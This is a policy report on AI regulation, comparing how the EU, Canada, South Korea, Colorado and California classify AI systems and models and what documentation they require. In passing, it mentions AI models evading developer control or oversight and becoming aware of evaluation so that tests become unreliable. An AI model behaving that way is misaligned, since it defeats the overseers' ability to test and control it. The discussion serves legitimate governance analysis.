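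People can also ask a deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Fines for breaking high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €35 million or 7% for a banned practice. The limit for smaller companies is the lower of the two amounts.

### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for a particular job, and shows recruiters the highest scorers first. None of the bans applies to this tool. If the company added a feature that judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews, the Commission would treat that feature as banned emotion recognition.

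The tool is not a regulated product, so the Annex I route does not apply. Annex III, however, lists recruitment, and the Commission's draft guidelines give screening CVs and ranking applicants as examples. A tool is covered if it appreciably influences the hiring decision, even when a recruiter makes the final call. The exemption does not apply, because scoring applicants is neither procedural nor preparatory. Scoring is also profiling, since the tool uses personal data to predict how well someone would do the job. The tool is therefore high-risk, and if it also chats with applicants, Article 50 applies as well.

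If the tool instead only converts CVs to a standard format and sorts degrees into standard categories, without scoring anyone, the Commission regards this as a preparatory task. The company can then claim the exemption, record its reasons and register the tool.

Changing the customer has a greater effect. If job applicants use similar software to compare their CVs with a job advertisement and improve them, the tool falls outside the Annex III category because the employer does not control it. The company then needs neither an exemption nor a registration.

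Small features can also change how a system is classified. Under the draft guidelines, a program that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt. If the program selects the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those qualifications affect who gets the job. The distinction is sensible, but it illustrates Kaminski's worry about "cliff effects", since one extra function brings a long list of duties.

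An employer that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants gives it a high-risk purpose, and can legally become its developer and take on the developer's duties. The original developer must normally supply documentation and technical help, but under Regulation 2026/1744 it is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. A small firm could then have all the duties of a developer but little of the information it needs to meet them. Many such firms may not realise that the rules apply to them.

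### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published a regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
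| Most disclosure duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI output, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet the Act's general requirements were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. Without standards, a company would have had to guess how accurate its system and how good its data had to be, and might have had to redo the work. The law firm Cooley reports that industry and member states had both raised concerns about the timetable.

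Startups were also worried about costs. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German AI startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, recommended a delay. It quotes a 2021 estimate, made for the Commission, that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. The startups' median total funding ranged from €1.4 million to €2.4 million depending on the risk tier, so one high-risk product could use roughly a tenth to a fifth of what a typical startup had raised. The delay does not remove this cost, but finished standards should reduce it.

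Digital-rights groups opposed the Commission's wider package of changes to EU digital law, which they called a rollback of people's rights. The EU's data protection authorities accepted some simplification but objected to a proposal to stop registering exempted systems. Parliament and the member states rejected that proposal and kept a shorter form of registration. This was a good decision because the registration database is one of the few ways for the public to learn that a developer has exempted its own system from the high-risk duties.

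The effects of the delay may last much longer than sixteen months. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The makers of the CV tool could launch it in November 2027 and go on selling the same version for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed, but systems for private employers have no such deadline. Most software companies update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which changes regulators consider significant.

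The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not count. For example, lift software that stops the doors closing on someone would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not.

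This change loosens the rules less than it seems to, because a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The makers of the waiting-time software would therefore have to show that a fault could not hurt passengers. The change for machinery is larger, because lawmakers moved it to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until it does, nobody can say whether the protection will be as good.

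### How well does the sorting work?

In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Later studies found higher shares, but also showed how hard it is to decide which tier a system belongs in.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German AI organisation, classified 106 systems that companies use in functions such as human resources, under the draft versions of the law. It put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in the low-risk class, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true high-risk share in this sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Most of the doubt concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The systems came from a library of use cases, not a random sample, and the exemption in Article 6(3) did not yet exist in its final form. The results are a poor guide to how common high-risk AI is, but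 good evidence that the early wording was unclear.

The institute's 2026 study is much larger, covering 2,451 uses of AI described on the websites of 628 German startups. Five language models voted on the tier for each use, and human experts then reviewed the results. The study assigned each startup to the tier of its riskiest use. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only disclosure duties and 48.3% were low-risk. None offered a banned system. The other 69 were too unclear to place, often because the tier depended on where the customer used the product. If all 69 were high-risk, high-risk startups would make up about 34% of the full sample.

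The appliedAI Institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German AI startups. This may be right, but the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted startups with at least one high-risk use. The average startup had almost four uses, so if high-risk uses were spread randomly among startups, a 7% share would give about a quarter of startups at least one. Uses within a company tend to be similar, so the true share is probably higher than 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range. The institute also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption, which would have moved some startups to a lower tier.

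The models' classifications matched the final human ones for 89.6% of startups. Nearly all their errors were on the cautious side, as they put 49 of the 270 low-risk startups in the high-risk class. Without the human review, the high-risk share would have been 35%. The models seem to have missed no high-risk startups, but this result is less reliable because the reviewers saw the models' answers first and may have been influenced by them.

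Companies classifying their own products have the opposite incentive, and no study has yet checked a large number of their decisions. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) comes closest. It reports on 78 employees of a large industrial company who used an online questionnaire that led them through the Act's categories. Researchers watched 11 of them classify their own AI projects, and the other 67 worked alone. Twenty-one of those 67 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of the 21 named the question about other EU product laws and outside assessment. Only half of the observed employees who gave feedback felt confident using the questionnaire alone.

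Participants also struggled with the term "safety component", which EU laws define in different ways. This supports the decision to clarify it in 2026. Some made mistakes about the banned practices because they considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. The study measured difficulty, not accuracy, so it does not show how many people chose the wrong tier. The participants worked for a company with more than 100,000 employees, and small firms without legal departments may well find the questions harder.

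Better guidance would help with unclear terms, but classification also requires both legal and technical expertise. In the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), which tested the draft law, the computer scientists spotted some high-risk cases that the legal scholar missed, and the legal scholar spotted others that they missed. A startup that leaves classification to only its lawyer or only its engineers is likely to miss some high-risk cases.

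### Canada's scores

Canada's federal government sorts systems by questionnaire instead of by a list of uses. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. The topics include the type of decision, the data, the people affected, how long the effects last, and whether they are reversible. The answers produce a percentage score that puts the system in one of four levels, from Level I (up to 25%) to Level IV (above 75%).

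Departments also answer questions about their safeguards. If they earn at least 80% of the available points, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system with a score of 55% could drop from Level III to Level II, which would allow it to make final decisions by itself. At Levels III and IV, a person must make them.

Scoring lets Canada treat two systems in the same field differently. The rules for a tool that delays a small payment by a week need not be as strict as those for one that decides whether someone may stay in the country. Departments' duties also increase over several levels instead of all starting at one threshold. But someone had to choose how many points each answer was worth, and a department just above a boundary has a reason to describe its safeguards generously to lower its score. Departments must publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can at least challenge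 them.

The directive has applied to federal departments since 2020 but does not cover private companies, so a Canadian bank that buys the CV tool does not have to complete the questionnaire. A bill that would have regulated "high-impact" private systems lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended.

### South Korea's "high-impact" class

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so its duties for sensitive uses apply almost two years before the EU's. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and lending. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, be able to explain results, arrange human oversight and keep records. The law has no tier of banned uses.

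A company unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry for confirmation. Such a service would have helped many of the people in Schnitzer and colleagues' study, who had to interpret the EU's terms alone. These requests also show the government difficult cases early, but the ministry will need enough experts to answer promptly.

The penalties are much lighter than in Europe. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Small companies therefore lose less if they misclassify a system, but large companies have little financial reason to put a borderline system in the stricter class.

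### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person. These included decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and healthcare. The CV tool would have been high-risk there too. Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination, so unlike the EU's, it had no separate route for product safety. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers had to assess their systems' effects.

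The act also gave individuals more rights. A rejected applicant would have received the reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. The EU focuses more on checks before sale, which can prevent harm to people who never find out that software rejected them. Colorado's approach could have caught mistakes that appear only in individual cases, provided applicants used their rights.

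These duties were to start on 1 February 2026. After technology companies and others complained about the law's cost and breadth, Colorado legislators postponed the duties to 30 June 2026. They then replaced the act with a narrower law before the duties took effect, so the original design was never tested in practice.

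## Sorting models by computation, capability or company size

A law that lists sensitive uses can classify a CV-screening tool, but it has no good way to classify the general-purpose model behind the tool, because that model has no single use. If lawmakers classified a model as high-risk because someone could use it for hiring, nearly every general-purpose model would be high-risk.

Some of the worst dangers also don't involve a sensitive use. California's SB 53 covers the risk that a model gives expert help with biological or chemical weapons, carries out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evades its developer's control. A model could evade control before the company has sold it to anyone. Lawmakers have therefore sorted models by features other than their use, chiefly the computation used in training, the model's capabilities, and the size of the company that made it.

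### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU, must also test for that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to models that have them. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

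A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof and must base its argument on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the upper tier.

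The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. The EU therefore treats computation as evidence of danger, but other evidence can outweigh it.

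### The American thresholds

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same threshold, which is ten times the EU's. Our World in Data, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 19 months.

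A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run it intends to take past the threshold. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and assess catastrophic risk, while smaller ones have lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which use the same two thresholds.

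| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Can a developer contest its status above the threshold? | Yes, by showing that the model poses no systemic risk | The law provides no procedure |
| Can the law reach a capable model below it? | Yes, if the Commission designates the model | No |
| Does revenue matter? | Not for classification | Yes, above $500 million the full duties apply |

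The revenue test spares small firms the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's research is. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing has only the lighter duties. A fast-growing company can also delay the heavier duties for a year, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. The bill's sponsors raised the threshold to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

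### What counts, and how to estimate it

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens. In the second stage, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. SB 53 counts the computation used in both stages and in any other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

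A developer therefore can't restart the count by giving an updated model a new name. Suppose it spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training and 1.5 × 10^25 on each of two updates. The first update brings the total to 9.5 × 10^25, just below California's threshold. The second brings it to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model.

The EU's count also includes computation used to generate artificial training data. California's SB 53 mentions neither this nor distillation, a technique for training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Omitting distillation could matter a good deal, because a distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability with a small training total of its own. Neither law counts the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, although many recent models do better when they work longer on each answer.

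Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the compute for pretraining:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only these "active" parameters.

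For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

The model's pretraining used 7.2 × 10^25 operations, about seven times the EU threshold and 72% of the American one. The developer could add 2.8 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, nearly 40% of the amount used for pretraining, before reaching the American threshold of 10^26.

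An auditor could check the figure against the hardware. If 25,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of full speed, together they perform 10^19 operations a second, and the training run should have taken about 83 days. A developer that reported the same run on the same chips but took 200 days would need to explain the difference.

### The case for compute and the case against it

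*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, sets out the main defence of sorting models by compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Companies already track their compute because it is expensive, and they know roughly how much they will use before they begin training. The EU's legislators relied on this last point. The AI Act's preamble, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, expects developers to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. A regulator can then prepare for a model before it exists, which it could not do if it had to wait for tests of the finished model.

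Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination, without claiming that it measures risk well. They would leave the choice of safeguards to other evidence. SB 53 works in roughly this way. Compute determines which models are covered, and large developers then set their own capability thresholds for deciding how dangerous each model is.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed compute threshold. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and techniques applied after pretraining can greatly improve a model's abilities with little extra compute. A fixed threshold would therefore miss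 dangerous models and burden harmless ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also warns of both errors.

As with other risk tiers, missing a dangerous model usually does more harm than checking a harmless one, especially if the law has no other way to reach the missed model.

### Frontier models below the American threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a colleague of Kaplan's clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The models therefore seem to fall below the threshold even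 with both stages of training included, though some doubt remains because SB 53 doesn't address distillation or artificial data.

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one of its models crossed the computation threshold, which is all the definition requires. But SB 53 attaches many of its duties to individual frontier models. If Anthropic released a model that had used 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, it would not have to publish a transparency report for it, even if the model were the best in the world. If that model then caused a critical safety incident, the law would encourage Anthropic to report it but not require it to. Anthropic already publishes transparency reports voluntarily, so the public may not notice the gap until a less willing company releases a model below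 the threshold without one.

A company that keeps all its models within the threshold is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Such companies may soon match today's best models. Suppose the best model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and improved methods then cut the requirement to a third. A rival could build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations and remain outside the law, because the definition requires more than that.

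Other developers use far more compute. Our World in Data cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times the American threshold. Models from two frontier companies can therefore differ roughly tenfold in compute.

The EU is in a better position because its presumption covers every model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and the Commission can designate a capable model below 10^25. It is unclear from Kaplan's statement whether any Claude model used fewer than 10^25 operations.

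The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check compute. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and Our World in Data notes that about half of Epoch's notable models, including many of the newest, have no compute figure. An auditor with access to a developer's records could estimate compute much more accurately, as could the companies that rent out computing power, since they know how many chips a customer used and for how long. SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given those companies duties too, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 applies only to developers.

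### Who can move the thresholds

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, including those of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two conditions better than most alternatives, so the department may well keep it in some form.

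The department can only make recommendations, and changing the threshold requires a new law. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed this power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators had some reason to keep the decision, since whoever sets the threshold decides which companies have to comply, but passing a new law takes longer. If California changed its threshold and New York and Illinois did not, the three states' laws would no longer cover the same companies.

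The European Commission can change the EU's thresholds through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission explains in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the upper tier should follow the state of the art and may also change as society adapts to more advanced models.

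Changing the threshold would not solve the problem for long in either place. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, the law would probably cover the Claude models that Kaplan described, but it would also cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, and more of them each year. Raising the threshold would exempt those older models, but it would also miss even more of the efficient new ones.

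### Testing what a model can do

An alternative is to test models directly for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Many developers' safety frameworks already list abilities that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards, such as enabling people with basic training to make biological weapons.

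A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a count of operations, and it doesn't become outdated when training becomes cheaper. A model that gives novices substantial help with a weapon is just as dangerous whether it took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train. This is why the EU Act makes capability the legal criterion and uses compute only to presume that a model meets it.

But a developer can't run capability tests before it has a model, so under a law based only on these tests, a company could not know at the planning stage whether it was covered. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Testers who give a model good tools and several attempts may find abilities that hurried testers miss, and a company has a reason to test less thoroughly if a high score would bring heavier duties. The funder Open Philanthropy, in a call for research on capability testing, warned that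 rules based on capabilities need accurate tests and that the tests were "not on track" for this role.

Capability tests are a poor way to decide which companies must report to a regulator, because a company could avoid the duty by testing its models badly. They are much better for deciding what a company already under supervision must do next, because the regulator can then ask how it carried out the tests.

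### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This measure would depend less on the skill of testers. He published OpenAI's figures to start the comparison. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which would make ordinary tests less reliable.

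Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the average of the model's losses, where the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower score means better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If he is using natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at this level typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%, because the negative natural logarithm of 0.5 is about 0.69.

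Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal is meant to pace development, but a legislature could also use perplexity to define a regulatory tier. Perplexity would improve on compute in one respect, because it reflects gains in pretraining efficiency that an operation count does not capture.

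Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's figures in response and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but he objects to basing a limit on it for three reasons. Perplexity measures pretraining and ignores reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game. Finally, a perplexity limit would push companies to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, because the resulting gains would not count toward the limit.

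OpenAI's history supports the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mostly through later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative about current models, but this is of little help to a regulator, who can't know which stage of training will produce the next advance.

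Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look better, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.4, its loss per token is 1.4 when the word is one token and 0.7 when it is two, although the prediction is no better. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion. Developers would still have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data, which probably requires an outside body to hold it.

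### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to the company as a whole, as they propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggest spending on AI research and development as one way to decide which companies to cover. Governments already regulate banks and insurers this way, examining how the whole business manages risk as well as the products it sells.

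A company-level rule suits frontier AI because much of the danger comes from how a company operates. Weak security could let a thief copy a model, and staff may use an unreleased model for months before the public hears of it. The rule would cover these risks without a new argument about each model. It would also depend less on the cost of any single training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company's total budget includes its experiments as well as the final run. Companies can't easily hide spending on that scale, and their accountants already record it.

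Tests of company size in the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than $500 million a year spent on AI research. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, these could identify a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. The initiative also uses a threshold of more than 500 AI employees, which is a weaker measure because a small team can build a powerful model.

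The main weakness of regulating by company size is that a small company may produce a dangerous model, perhaps by adapting one released by a larger company. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A company-level rule also has to define AI spending carefully, or a carmaker that buys a lot of AI software could fall under rules meant for frontier model developers.

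California could keep its compute threshold and still close much of the gap that Kaplan revealed. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the threshold, until amendments excluded them, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. If legislators restored that coverage for large frontier developers, those companies would have the same duties for their efficient new models as for their expensive ones. A lower threshold for each model, or an exemption for clearly less capable models, could spare the companies from reporting on every minor product. A large company with no model above 10^26 operations would still be exempt, so the definition of a frontier developer would need a second test, such as research spending.

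In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to go further, including baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopts them, a developer just below the threshold would have at least some duties. The state would then have to keep those standards light enough for a small firm to meet, the problem the thresholds were meant to avoid.

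## What model documentation must contain and who may see it

Researchers designed the standard forms of AI documentation years before any law required them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a datasheet for every dataset, an idea borrowed from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet records why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it.

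Much of a datasheet consists of answers to set questions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists several, such as who funded the dataset, whether it is a sample of something larger, and whether information about people came directly from them or from third parties. The answers can explain faults that a test of the finished product would only detect. Suppose the makers of a CV-screening tool learned from a datasheet that all their hiring records came from one company, which had mostly hired men. They would have a likely explanation for why the tool ranked women lower, and would know to look for better data.

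A model card does a similar job for the model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short document with nine sections, which *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists:

- model details, such as the version, the licence and whom to contact
- intended use
- factors that may affect performance, such as the age of the people in a photograph
- metrics, including how the developer calculated them
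- evaluation data, on which the developer tested the model
- training data
- quantitative analyses, meaning the test results, including results for separate groups
- ethical considerations, such as sensitive data and foreseeable risks
- caveats and recommendations

According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the original model card proposal included two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic comment detector. Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each group because a smile detector could have a low overall error rate and still fail often on older people.

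### From model cards to system cards

Model cards suit products built for a single task. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use or every group of people it might affect, so these developers write mainly about dangerous abilities and safeguards, often in a document called a system card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model and how the company had trained it to refuse. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, training data or training compute, citing competition and safety. Readers therefore learned more about the model's dangers than a typical model card would have told them, but less about how it was built.

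Some companies now also publish risk reports, which assess the overall danger their models pose. All these documents were voluntary at first, so each company could decide what to include. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but says that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information.

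### What the public can read

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows that this duty also covers open-source developers, although the AI Act exempts many of them from other documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is required because training data may include copyrighted work. Developers must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which distinguishes sources such as web pages, private datasets, users' data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. They must also give the size of the data within broad ranges and describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content. A newspaper that suspects a company of copying its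 articles can start by checking the summary, but the summary need not list every article.

California similarly requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post documentation about the training data. The legislative digest of the state's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) mentions this requirement, which comes from a separate law.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, an account of how the company manages catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have adopted the same requirement. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics for the framework. A developer must describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also explain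 how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to safety incidents, and handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The remaining topics are recognised standards, internal governance and updates to the framework.

The framework binds the company that writes it, because the state can seek a fine if the company breaks it. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike an easily checked promise to delay release if a model doubles novices' success at one step of making a weapon. New York's act reduces the problem by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail". California's law lacks this phrase, and Singer and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices the state still has to make.

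Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can change a framework at any time, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard just before a release and explain the change publicly only afterwards.

The three states also require a transparency report whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information counts as the report, so companies that already publish thorough cards may have little to add.

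None of the three laws requires a transparency report to cover the model's training data, its accuracy at ordinary tasks or its results for different groups of people, all of which belong in a model card. A developer could comply fully and still tell a hospital almost nothing about whether the model is suitable for triage.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to verify. Researchers could use software to compare many reports at once, but the act sets no common tests or measures, so the results may not be comparable.

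California's rules have applied since January 2026. New York's start on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's act takes effect the same day, but its duty to publish a framework begins a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act gives no later date for transparency reports, so for a year large developers may have to summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, they will already have one for California.

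### What companies building on a model receive

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information that a model's developer must give to companies that build products on the model. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of systems it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to connect the model to other software. The developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it prepared the data.

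The list does not mention test results. The vendor of a hospital triage tool might learn how many pages of notes the model can read at once, but not how often it underestimates chest pain. However, Article 53 also requires the information to let the vendor understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet its own legal duties. A vendor can cite this broader standard to ask for more, although the developer can still withhold trade secrets.

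A vendor that gets no adequate answer can complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened in July. The complaint must give reasons and enough information to assess the alleged breach. The Commission handles complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones. A small vendor that depends on a single model company may hesitate to complain, since the company might guess who did.

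The hospital has no right to the Annex XII information because it uses the system rather than building it. It depends on the vendor's instructions. If the model company discloses a weakness and the vendor fails to pass it on, the hospital may never find out.

### What regulators can ask for

Regulators can see more than anyone else outside the company. The model file in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* contains much of the same information as Annex XII, but also explains how the developer trained the model, why it made the main design choices, how it looked for unsuitable or biased data, and how much computation and energy it used. Developers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations, the results and, where applicable, their adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

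For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Annex IV* page requires a file on the finished product. The developer of the triage tool would have to describe its intended purpose, any pre-trained model used and how it was modified, the measures for human oversight, and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The file must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and accuracy figures for the specific groups of people the tool will be used on. Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for its description of training data. Its requirements are closer to the early research proposals than those in the EU's documents for general-purpose models, probably because a system with a stated purpose is easier to test.

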